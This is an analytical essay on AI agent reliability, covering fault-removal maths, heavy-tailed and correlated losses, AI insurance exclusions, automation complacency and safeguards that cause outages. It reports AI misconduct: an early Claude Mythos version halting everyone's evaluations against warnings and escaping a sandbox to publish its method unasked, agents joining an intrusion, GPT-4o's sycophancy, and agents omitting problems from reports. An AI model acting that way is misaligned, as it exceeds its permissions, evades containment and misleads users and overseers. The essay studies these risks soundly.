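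Thomas (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, recommends Edward Adams's classic study *Optimizing preventive service of software products* (1984) on how the number of faults relates to the frequency of failures. Adams found that most faults in widely used IBM software almost never caused failures. A few faults with high failure rates caused most of the problems. Users ran into these early, and removing them brought most of the benefit. For faults that turned up only after hundreds of months of use, a typical customer did better to wait for the problem than to install a preventive fix, partly because fixes sometimes introduce new faults.

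If a program has 10 faults that each cause a failure every 100 hours, and 1,000 faults that each cause one every million hours, it will fail about once every ten hours. Fixing the 10 frequent faults would reduce this to once every thousand hours. Reliability would improve a hundredfold, with 99% of the faults still in the program.

For routine errors this hardly matters, because each remaining fault so rarely causes one. But how often a fault causes an error may be unrelated to how much damage it does. If 1% of faults of either kind could cause a disaster, the program had about ten such faults before the hundredfold improvement and still has about ten after it.

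### A ceiling on the remaining failure rate

In work for the British nuclear industry, Bishop and Bloomfield derived a limit on how often the remaining faults can cause failures (*A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*). They assumed that engineers find and remove each fault the first time it causes a failure.

Take one fault that causes λ failures per hour of use. The chance that it is still there after T hours is e^(−λT), so its expected contribution to the failure rate at that point is

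λ × e^(−λT)

A fault with a high λ has almost certainly shown itself and gone. A fault with a very low λ is probably still there but rarely does anything. The worst value lies between them. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives e^(−λT) × (1 − λT) = 0, so λ = 1/T, and the contribution of such a fault is 1/(eT). No fault can contribute more than that. For N faults, therefore,

failure rate after T hours ≤ N / (eT)

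A program that starts with 100 faults will, after 10,000 hours of use, fail on average no more than once every 272 hours. After a million hours, it will fail on average no more than once every 27,000 hours or so. Calculating these limits requires knowing how many faults the program started with, but not how often each one causes a failure.

The true rate reaches the ceiling only if every fault has a λ of exactly 1/T. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that the ceiling is about four times too high if the faults' λ values are spread evenly across five orders of magnitude. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, they derive a lower ceiling, based on evidence that the λ values of real faults follow a bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale.

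The ceiling is inversely proportional to accumulated use. When use triples every year, accumulated use soon does too, so the ceiling falls threefold a year, which is the break-even case in the table above. Actual failures cannot continue at that pace forever because, with perfect repair, each fault can cause only one failure, so 100 faults can cause at most 100 failures.

The result assumes that fixing one fault leaves the failure rates of the others unchanged, that people keep using the program in the same way, and that engineers correct every fault as soon as it causes a failure. Bishop and Bloomfield examined what happens when these assumptions don't hold. If users start using a new part of the program, the failure rate jumps and then comes down again. A faulty repair adds a new fault, which has been in use for less time than the original ones. If engineers need five failures to track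 down each fault, the ceiling on the failure rate is five times as high.

Field data agree with the theory reasonably well. Bishop and Bloomfield used a refined version of the limit to forecast the reliability of one generation of telephone switching equipment as its failure rate fell from about one a day to about one a year. The forecasts were accurate to within a factor of three. Reliability dipped after long use, apparently because new sites used the switches differently.

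Language models fit the assumptions badly. Nobody knows how to count the faults in a neural network, and retraining a model to fix one behaviour can change others, as may have happened when GPT-6.1 Astra became more persistent. Users also give each new model harder work. And if an agent leaves a problem out of its report, engineers may never learn about the fault.

### When a new model arrives every few months

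Replacing the model creates a different problem, because users have not yet run into the new faults. Bishop and Bloomfield argue that the faults an upgrade introduces make little difference in the long run, once the program's total hours of use are many times what they were at the upgrade, but a developer that releases a new model every quarter never reaches that point.

The table compares three developers whose systems each get a million hours of use per quarter. Each system starts with 100 faults, which its developer repairs perfectly. The rates are upper bounds at the end of the fifth year, just before the next release.

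| What the developer does | Highest possible failure rate |
|---|---|
| Keeps one model and repairs it | One failure in 544,000 hours |
| Adds 10 new faults with each quarterly release | One in 67,000 hours |
| Releases an entirely new model with 100 faults each quarter | One in 27,000 hours |

The ceiling for the developer that keeps its model is one-twentieth of the ceiling for the developer that starts again every quarter. In the middle case, faults introduced after the first release account for seven-eighths of the ceiling, although each release adds only a few.

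Real releases are probably somewhere between the last two rows. A new model may share training data and methods with the old one, and developers can keep every test they built from past failures. Testing before release also adds to T, to the extent that it resembles real use. After the problems with its long-running model, OpenAI built new tests from the failures it had seen and reports that improving on those tests made the model safer in actual use. But its existing tests had missed those failures because the model could work for longer and behaved in ways that earlier models had not.

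Replacing a model does have one advantage, since it also removes faults that nobody has discovered. A fault that causes a failure once in ten million hours has only a 10% chance of appearing during a model's million hours of service. Otherwise it does no harm, and the developer learns nothing from it. If the next model has just as many faults of this kind, the hourly rate of these failures barely changes, even if the developer repairs every fault that appears. For such failures d is close to 1, and their number grows as fast as use does. The rate can fall only if training produces models with fewer rare faults to begin with, including faults that nobody has seen yet.

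## Why a few large losses can outweigh the rest

Expected harm depends on the expected number of serious failures, but also on how large one failure can become and how many can happen at once.

### How large a single loss can be

The simplest model of a heavy tail, where very large losses make up much of the total, is the Pareto distribution. It gives the chance that a loss X exceeds an amount x as

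P(X > x) = (m / x)^α, for x ≥ m

Here m is the smallest loss counted, and the tail exponent α controls how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Losses above $10 million are 10^α times as rare as losses above $1 million, which is 1,000 times if α is 3 but only about 16 times if α is 1.2.

If α is above 1, the average loss is α × m / (α − 1). To see how much of the total comes from the largest losses, take the largest fraction q of them. They start at m × q^(−1/α). Above any starting point the curve has the same shape as the whole, so their average exceeds the overall average by the same factor, q^(−1/α). Since they are only a fraction q of all losses, their share of the total is

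share of expected loss = q^(1 − 1/α)

The table applies this to losses of at least $1,000.

| | α = 3 | α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $1,260 | $1,780 |
| Average loss | $1,500 | $6,000 |
| The largest 1% start at | $4,600 | $46,000 |
| One loss in a million exceeds | $100,000 | $100 million |
| Share of expected loss from the largest 1% | 5% | 46% |

The medians in the two columns differ by about $500, while the one-in-a-million losses differ by a factor of 1,000. If a developer prevents half of all losses outside the largest 1%, the failure rate falls by almost half in both cases. The expected loss falls by 48% if α is 3, but by only 27% if α is 1.2.

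When α is between 1 and 2, the average loss is finite but the variance, the usual measure of spread, is infinite. When α is 1 or below, the average is infinite too, so the running average of past losses never settles, because sooner or later a new record loss pushes it up again.

### Why past averages mislead

Even where a true average exists, a heavy tail makes it hard to estimate. When α is 1.2, about 32% of the expected loss comes from events rarer than one in a thousand. A record of 1,000 incidents has a 37% chance of containing none of these events, in which case its average will be around $4,100 instead of the true $6,000. About 1.6% of such records contain a loss above $10 million, which adds more than $10,000 to the average. Most records therefore make the system look safer than it is, while a few make it look far worse. Halving the typical error takes about 64 times as many incidents,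 compared with four times as many when the variance is finite.

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, argues in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) that people in finance often accept that their losses have fat tails but still use averages as if they didn't. In one of his examples, a plot of stock market returns, a distribution with thinner tails might fit the data if a single point, the crash of 1987, were removed. An analyst working in 1986 would have had little reason to choose the distribution with fatter tails.

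Real losses have a limit, so their average is finite. A data breach, for example, cannot expose more records than exist, and *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) puts the largest possible breach in the tens of billions of records. In the example with α at 1.2, a distant limit changes little, since ruling out every loss above $1 billion lowers the expected loss by only about 6%. If α is 0.7, the limit largely determines the expected loss, and raising the limit tenfold doubles the expected loss. Knowing that a limit exists therefore helps only if somebody knows roughly where it is.

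### What records of cyber losses show

Cyber losses are probably the closest well-studied comparison for losses from AI agents, although many of them come from deliberate attacks. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) estimated a tail exponent of 0.7, give or take 0.1, for the number of personal identities lost per breach. The exponent was the same for different kinds and sizes of organisation. Because it is below 1, total losses grow more than proportionally with time, so ten times as many years would result in roughly 27 times as many lost identities.

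Only six cyber catastrophes in the past decade cost around a billion dollars or more, which is too few to fit a curve to. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) therefore included smaller events in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*. They used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events that each hit at least two organisations. They ranked the events by number of victims, because insurance claims don't show the full economic loss. The tail exponent was 0.74, which means that events with ten times as many victims are only about 5.5 times as rare.

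Henderson and colleagues extend the curve and expect an event 100 times the size of their largest about once every 206 years, with losses of up to $200 billion. The estimate is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 621 years across their repeated fits. They still find it encouraging because five natural disasters in the last 20 years each cost more than $100 billion. A heavy-tailed risk can still be insurable if insurers can pay for the worst plausible loss.

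Other studies find thinner tails or are inconclusive. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) fitted cybercrime complaints with a curve that corresponds to an exponent of about 1.24, which would mean that the largest 1% of losses make up about 41% of the expected loss. The main alternative to the Pareto distribution is the lognormal, in which the logarithms of losses follow a bell curve. The two can look almost the same over the observed range, but the lognormal's tail eventually thins out and its average is always finite. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) reviews studies that fit breach sizes with lognormal curves and others that use a Pareto curve with a cut-off. In the 2019 study of data breaches, a lognormal and a cut-off Pareto fitted large hacks equally well. Henderson and colleagues could not rule out either alternative, and both fitted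 their data very slightly better than the plain Pareto.

Researchers also disagree about whether breaches are getting larger. Maillart and Sornette found a stable distribution, while the 2019 study found that the largest hacks were growing. Some of the disagreement about exponents comes from measuring different things. Henderson and colleagues cite research showing that the cost per record falls as breaches get larger. If a breach with ten times as many records costs only five times as much, an exponent of 0.7 for records corresponds to about 1.0 for money.

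Studies of monetary losses find heavy tails. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examined losses from 2008 to 2020 and found that errors in configuring or installing IT systems were one of the three categories with the highest average loss. Accidents, like attacks, can therefore cause losses in the tail.

### Whether AI losses have a heavy tail

AI incident data cannot yet support a fit of this kind. Henderson and colleagues had more than 150 comparable events and still could not distinguish between the candidate curves. Public lists of AI incidents mix malfunctions with misuse, and many lawsuits end in private settlements. Analysts who need probabilities for extreme losses therefore have to assume them. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) starts from data on older machines, adds a small chance of an extreme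 failure, and lets experts set its probability and severity. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which develops a method for insuring agents, uses cyber incidents to check its categories of loss but does not estimate agents' claim rates from them.

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that AI incidents are becoming less frequent relative to use but more severe. They estimate that from 2023 to 2025 incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over that period. They caution that the data is too noisy and covers too short a period for strong conclusions. They also see the largest losses rising, from a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented in 2022 to wrongful death suits in 2025.

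A rising maximum loss is weak evidence that the tail is getting heavier, because more incidents produce a larger record even if the distribution stays the same. With α at 1.2, four times as many incidents make the largest one about three times as large. The amounts sought in lawsuits are also only claims, and courts may award much less or nothing. A better reason to expect larger losses is that agents now do work in which a single mistake can cost more. The company that led the report, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells AI insurance. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) notes that some in the industry call its warnings overblown and a way to promote new products.

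### When failures coincide

Many modest failures can also add up to a disaster if they happen together. Suppose a million companies each run an AI agent, and each agent has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious failure in any year. If the agents fail independently, there will be one failure a year on average, and more than ten in a year only about once every 100 million years.

If the agents are perfectly linked, a hidden fault makes either all of them fail or none. Each year, there is a one-in-a-million chance that all million agents fail at once, and otherwise none do. The average is still one failure a year. If the companies were split evenly among three models with unrelated faults, a mass failure would be three times as likely and a third as large.

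Linked failures also make a clean record less informative. Ten years without a failure among a million agents amount to ten million trials if the agents fail independently, but only ten if they always fail together.

Real systems lie between these extremes. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 80% of deployments depend on just three model providers, but those deployments use different instructions, tools and permissions, so a fault in one model may not harm every customer. A shared supplier can also cause many failures at once, as CrowdStrike did with its faulty software update in 2024, and the failure of a central service can stop a whole fleet of robotaxis. Agents can also act together, as when they joined one another in the Hugging Face intrusion.

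### Safeguards with a shared weakness

The same problem weakens backups. Suppose a company has two safeguards that each miss one dangerous action in 1,000. If they fail independently, both miss the same action only once in a million times. Engineers use the beta-factor model to estimate what happens when they don't. It assumes that a fraction β of each safeguard's failures has a cause that disables both. If each safeguard fails with probability q, then

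P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q at 0.001 and β at 0.1, shared causes contribute 0.0001 to the chance that both safeguards miss an action, and coincidences contribute less than 0.000001. The pair therefore misses about one action in 10,000, which is ten times better than one safeguard but 100 times worse than two independent safeguards. In this model, a third safeguard with the same shared weakness would reduce the miss rate by less than 1%.

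Improving each safeguard may not help much either. If engineers removed nine-tenths of the failures that the safeguards don't share, tests of each safeguard alone would show its miss rate falling more than fivefold, to about one action in 5,300. The pair would still miss one in 10,000, because the failures they share would remain.

The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every safeguard, when a real one may disable only two out of three. It also requires an estimate of β. One of the best-known experiments on shared faults concerned N-version programming, a method for ordinary software in which several teams write programs from the same specification and the system accepts the answer that most of the programs give. The method relies on separately written programs failing on different inputs.

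In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write a small anti-missile program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random test cases, and the researchers then ran each program on a million more. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

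At least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. Independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Four students compared angles by comparing their cosines, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others.

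Redundancy still helped a good deal. By Knight and Leveson's published counts, an average program failed about 700 times in the million cases, and an average pair failed together about 13 times. Pairing therefore reduced failures about fiftyfold, but would have reduced them nearly 2,000-fold if the programs had failed independently. In the beta-factor model, β was about 2%. The result comes from one short program, and Knight and Leveson stress that it does not show that N-version programming never works. Some supporters of the method criticised the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of misdescribing it.

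### Language models that make the same mistakes

Cheap AI-written code has revived interest in N-version programming. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started using language models to write many versions of the same program. Companies can also ask several models the same question or have one model check another. These methods all work best if the models make different mistakes.

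Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one dataset and 60% on another, at least roughly double the rate expected by chance. Models with shared characteristics agreed more. So did more accurate models, which suggests that the remaining errors may become more alike as models improve. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on over 99.8% of their shared errors, although neither company had announced a direct connection between them.

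*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the vote could not identify which one. Weaker models will have lowered the vote's accuracy, but independent errors would have more than made up for that. If 15 models were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right about 95% of the time.

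*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.77, averaging the forecasts of three equally good models reduces error variance by only about 15%, compared with 67% if their errors were unrelated. Part of the correlation may reflect outcomes that no forecaster could have foreseen, so the comparison with people is only rough.

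These studies measured wrong answers, not dangerous actions. A model that shares another model's misconceptions about Colombian law might still notice when the other model is about to delete a database. Still, the results are a good reason to measure how often a safeguard and the model it supervises fail together before multiplying their failure rates.

### One update for every user

Failures are more closely correlated across copies of the same model than across different models, because one update can change every copy at once. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic: it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week and acknowledged that one default personality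 could not suit all of them.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version, as one would expect if it flattered them. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

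By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Because OpenAI controlled the model centrally, the fault had reached everyone within two days, but the company could also correct it for everyone about as quickly. That is an advantage over a fault that thousands of customers have to fix separately. A central fix doesn't undo harm that has already happened, though, and a faster or less visible failure might do most of its damage before anyone reacts.

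### How insurers treat linked AI losses

Insurers have a financial interest in whether failures coincide. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If claims are independent, the total will nearly always be between $70 million and $130 million. If they are perfectly linked, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing that year and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. Selling more policies makes the yearly total proportionally steadier when claims are independent, but it increases the size of the rare loss when they are linked.

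In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that several large American insurers wanted to exclude AI from company policies. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* names AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, which had asked regulators for permission. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) relays Aon's view that they could not absorb an error by one AI provider that led to 10,000 claims at once.

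Insurers have other reasons for the exclusions besides linked losses. WR Berkley's proposed wording would bar any claim connected with actual or alleged use of AI, including an isolated mistake by one customer's chatbot. AIG told regulators that claims would probably increase over time, though it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. Insurers also have little loss history for setting prices.

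The exclusions became easier to adopt in January 2026, when Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued forms for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. Verisk's definition, quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, covers any trained system that can create content or responses, which would include most agents built on language models. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, according to a count in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

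A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't show how many policies contain one. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that customers' choices and negotiations would influence how widely insurers used exclusions, and that some insurers might charge extra for the risk instead. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate from March 2026 that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was still in ordinary policies that neither mentioned nor charged for it.

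Leading cyber insurers, by contrast, now state explicitly that they cover AI. Infosecurity Magazine warns that this cover can be limited. A company with $5 million of cyber insurance might have only $500,000 for an AI claim. Cyber policies also tend to be written for intrusions, so they may not pay when a company's own agent deletes records using valid credentials. Some insurers specifically exclude a single AI failure that affects many customers at once.

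Trout and colleagues want insurers to cover ordinary agent failures but, for now, exclude losses that start with a fault in the underlying model. They think insurers could offer a single company billions of dollars of cover by 2030, but they expect private insurers to offer almost none for catastrophes above about $50 billion. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop, modelled on the American scheme for nuclear accidents, for linked losses too large for private insurers.

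## How reliability gains can raise the risk of a large failure

People tend to give a dependable system more work, wider access and less supervision. A lower failure rate can therefore increase both exposure and severity, although the calculations so far have mostly treated them as independent of the failure rate. A safeguard that prevents many small failures can also cause a large one.

### Anthropic's best-aligned and riskiest model

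In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills. In the system card, Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released, by a significant margin, on almost everything the company could measure. Anthropic also judged that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

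Anthropic used mountain guides to explain how reliability gains can raise the risk of a large failure. A seasoned guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire seasoned guides for harder climbs and follow them to more remote and dangerous places, which can add more danger than the extra care removes.

Anthropic gave three reasons why the same could apply to a more capable model. The model can do more damage when it misunderstands a request or acts against its user's wishes, especially if it is good at hacking. It often picks methods that an ordinary user would not think of, so a quick look at its work reveals less. And because it usually does well, people let it work more independently, with more powerful tools, and watch it less closely, as Anthropic's own staff did after early versions performed well.

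When a researcher asked one of those early versions to stop a single evaluation on a shared server, it shut down all similar evaluations that anyone at the company was running, despite specific warnings to be careful. In a test, a simulated user asked another early version to break out of a sealed-off computer and send a message to a researcher. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

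Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use of the new model, nearly all involving early versions. Even those versions were less prone to unwanted actions than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Reckless actions had become rarer, but their consequences tended to be more dramatic. Anthropic attributes the higher risk to the new model's capabilities and the work people gave it, and found no decline in alignment.

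Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". This rating is a judgement, and it excludes misuse and honest mistakes, such as an agent deleting a database because it misread an instruction.

Anthropic also took some reassurance from the good record of its earlier models. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* calls that argument weak, and Anthropic itself gave it less weight than before, because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was unusually large. A safe record among less capable models does not show much about how a much more capable one would behave.

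### When extra use and less checking cancel the gain

For failures that a person could catch before they do harm, the number that get through depends on three things:

uncaught failures = actions × failure rate × share missed

Suppose an agent takes a million actions a year, one in 1,000 of them fails, and its users miss 10% of the failures. A new version fails a tenth as often. Its users respond by giving it four times as much work and checking it less carefully, so they now miss 40% of the failures.

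| | Old version | New version, nothing else changes | New version, four times the use | New version, four times the use and less checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions a year | 1 million | 1 million | 4 million | 4 million |
| Failures | 1,000 | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Caught | 900 | 90 | 360 | 240 |
| Missed | 100 | 10 | 40 | 160 |

Uncaught failures rise by 60%, from 100 to 160, even though total failures fall by 60%. More generally, if failures become *r* times rarer, use grows by a factor *a* and the share missed grows by a factor *c*, uncaught failures increase whenever

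a × c > r

In the example, 4 × 4 is 16, which is more than 10. If users also give the agent wider access, and each uncaught failure then does twice as much harm on average, total harm rises to 3.2 times its old level.

The users would probably draw the wrong conclusion from their own records. They catch 240 failures a year instead of 900, a fall of 73%, and might take this as a reason to check even less. Some of the missed failures will be discovered later, but a subtle software error can stay hidden for years.

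However, reduced checking can increase uncaught failures only up to a limit. Users who miss 10% of failures can at worst miss all of them, which is ten times as many. If use stays the same, a tenfold cut in the failure rate is therefore enough to offset the loss of all checking. With a hundredfold cut, users could stop checking and still have a tenth as many uncaught failures as before. Once the cut exceeds tenfold, only growth in use or in the harm per failure can cancel the gain, and neither has such a clear limit.

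### What happens to people who supervise reliable machines

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people make poor backups for dependable machines. Automation leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when it can't cope. People are bad at watching because they can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. They get worse at taking over because skills fade without practice. When they have to take over, something unusual has normally gone wrong, so they need more skill than for routine work. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

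Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a trusted machine too little. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured it in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Their participants used a simple flight simulator, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines for malfunctions. The system sometimes missed one, and participants had to spot it themselves. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

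Participants caught about four-fifths of the malfunctions that the automation missed when its reliability varied, but only about a third when its reliability was constant. This gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When participants had nothing else to do, they caught the malfunctions very efficiently under all conditions. Complacency in this experiment was therefore partly a problem of divided attention, so the finding is also relevant to someone who answers email while an agent works in another window.

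People overlooked more than three times as large a share of malfunctions when reliability was constant as when it changed, which is close to the fourfold increase in the example above. But the experiment did not measure how much less people check when a failure rate falls. It does suggest that consistency, one of the Princeton group's four dimensions of agent reliability, may make users less watchful as well as making an agent more predictable.

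*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. As machines took over more of a task, routine performance clearly improved and people's workload tended to fall. But when the automation failed, people with more automation coped worse and understood the situation less well. These costs seemed most likely to appear when machines went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action. The move from AI chatbots to agents is the same shift.

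In most of these experiments, people used simulated control panels for short periods. For agents, some of the best data comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), which examined how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 previous sessions did so in over 40%.

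Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for signs of trouble instead of approving every step. This could be a better way to supervise, since a person who approves hundreds of harmless commands will probably stop reading them. But an interruption comes too late if the bad action takes a second and cannot be undone. The figures do not show what share of serious failures each group misses, which the break-even condition requires. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

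### Why part of the gain usually survives

Checking less can be a sensible response to better reliability. Suppose a failure costs a user $100, and a check costs $1 of their time and catches 90% of failures. If 2% of actions fail, the user loses an average of $2 per action without checks. Checking reduces this to $1.20, with $1 for the check and $0.20 for the failures it misses. If the failure rate halves to 1%, the average cost is $1.10 with checks and $1 without, so the user is better off not checking.

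Losses from failures have then risen fivefold, from $0.20 to $1 per action, because the failure rate fell. The user is still $0.20 better off, so an increase in failures getting through does not alone show that anyone has become careless. The calculation goes wrong if the user considers only ordinary failures and ignores a rare one that costs $10 million, or if someone else bears the losses. A company that lets an agent act unchecked on its network saves staff time but may put its customers' data at risk.

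Economists and psychologists have long argued about how far people offset safety improvements by taking more risks. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Sam Peltzman claimed that American car-safety rules had not reduced total road deaths, because protected drivers drove more dangerously and shifted the harm towards pedestrians. Later work on seat belts did not support a complete offset. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), by Cohen and Einav, found that greater belt use reduced deaths, though by less than earlier estimates had suggested, and found no significant evidence that drivers had become more reckless.

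Anti-lock brakes are a less encouraging case. When a Munich taxi company fitted them to part of its fleet, Aschenbrenner and Biehl found that those taxis had about as many accidents as the others. Drivers can feel better brakes every time they use them, whereas a seat belt makes no difference to driving until there is a crash. AI reliability seems closer to the brakes, since users notice it every day and many adopt an agent to hand over more work.

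Developers can also tighten supervision as their systems improve. After the problems with its long-running model, OpenAI paused internal access. It restored limited access only after adding a monitor that reviews whole runs instead of single actions, and giving users more visibility and control. Anthropic asked outside users of Mythos Preview not to use it where a reckless action could do harm that was hard to reverse. This restriction limits the damage even if people check the model badly, but they also have to give up some of the work they wanted it for.

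### When the safeguard causes the failure

In *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail* (2017), the software engineer Lorin Hochstein suggested that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either a person's attempt to deal with a minor problem or unexpected behaviour in a component whose main purpose was to improve reliability.

Hochstein's evidence was three outages at Amazon's cloud service. In 2012, a program that monitored the health of storage servers had a memory leak, so it kept using more memory until the servers ran short. In 2015, healthy storage servers took themselves out of service by following a procedure that he presumed was meant to tolerate faults. In 2017, an engineer looking into a slow billing system entered a command incorrectly and removed far more servers than intended.

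In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) adds two cases from aviation: the loss of Air France flight 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which automatic control systems behaved in ways the pilots did not expect. He expects this pattern because a control system has to be more complex to handle more kinds of trouble, and the more complex it is, the harder it is for people to understand what it is doing when it fails.

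The examples make the conjecture plausible, but Hochstein picked them because they fit. A proper test would examine every major outage at a set of companies over several years, with a rule fixed in advance for deciding which ones count. The word "involve" also makes the conjecture easy to satisfy. Large computer systems have many monitors, backups and automatic repairs, so most big outages will involve at least one of them.

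Even if the conjecture is true, safeguards can do more good than harm. Suppose a service would have 100 major outages over some long period without safeguards. Safeguards prevent 95 of these and cause five new ones. The service then has ten major outages instead of 100, even though safeguards caused half of them. The risk of a large failure goes up only if the new outages are much worse than the old ones, or if one faulty safeguard can disable many services at once.

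Hochstein applies his idea to AI agents that would respond first when a company's software breaks down. Boris Tane, who founded a company on this premise, wants agents to fix whatever they can and wake a person only for something truly new. Hochstein expects this to work in many cases, but he worries that an agent will try to fix an incident it can't solve and make it worse. The people who step in will then face a problem that was already too hard for the agent, along with the effects of its failed repairs, perhaps while the agent is still making changes. They will also have had less practice, as Bainbridge warned, because the agent has been handling the easy incidents.

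No incident of exactly this kind supports the prediction yet. Hochstein's main example of surprising agent behaviour is the Hugging Face intrusion, in which OpenAI's agents were taking a test, not repairing anything. Three other cases involve security measures, though some fit the conjecture much better than others.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside an operating system, where it can detect attacks that ordinary programs would miss, but where a fault can also crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, the company sent its customers a small file to help the software recognise a new attack technique. The file required 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the 21st, it read memory it was not allowed to access, and Windows crashed.

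CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and had grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks. Many of the machines could not start up properly to receive the fix, so technicians had to repair them by hand. The insurer Parametrix estimated that America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly.

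This case is the clearest fit of the three. The crash could not have happened without the security software. The deep access that made the software effective protection also made the failure severe. The same update reached customers around the world within minutes, so the failures came all at once.

According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024), CrowdStrike also released the file because it trusted tests it had carried out in March, an automatic checker, and the success of earlier files of the same type. The checker had a bug and let the file through. The earlier files had worked because they did not use the 21st input, so their success gave no evidence about the part that failed, but it still made the company more confident.

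CrowdStrike released new versions of its main program in stages, so that customers could wait while others installed them first. It did not stage the small files, because it wanted protection against new attacks to arrive quickly. After the crash, it began staging these too. This makes a worldwide crash less likely but leaves some customers unprotected for longer, and nobody can be sure in advance which delay an attacker will exploit.

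### The US outages of November 2026

In November 2026, a series of outages hit American companies and government agencies within a week, and many people suspected a common cause. Protos' *LIVE* (2026) lists the incidents day by day, including failures at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, several banks and the National Security Agency.

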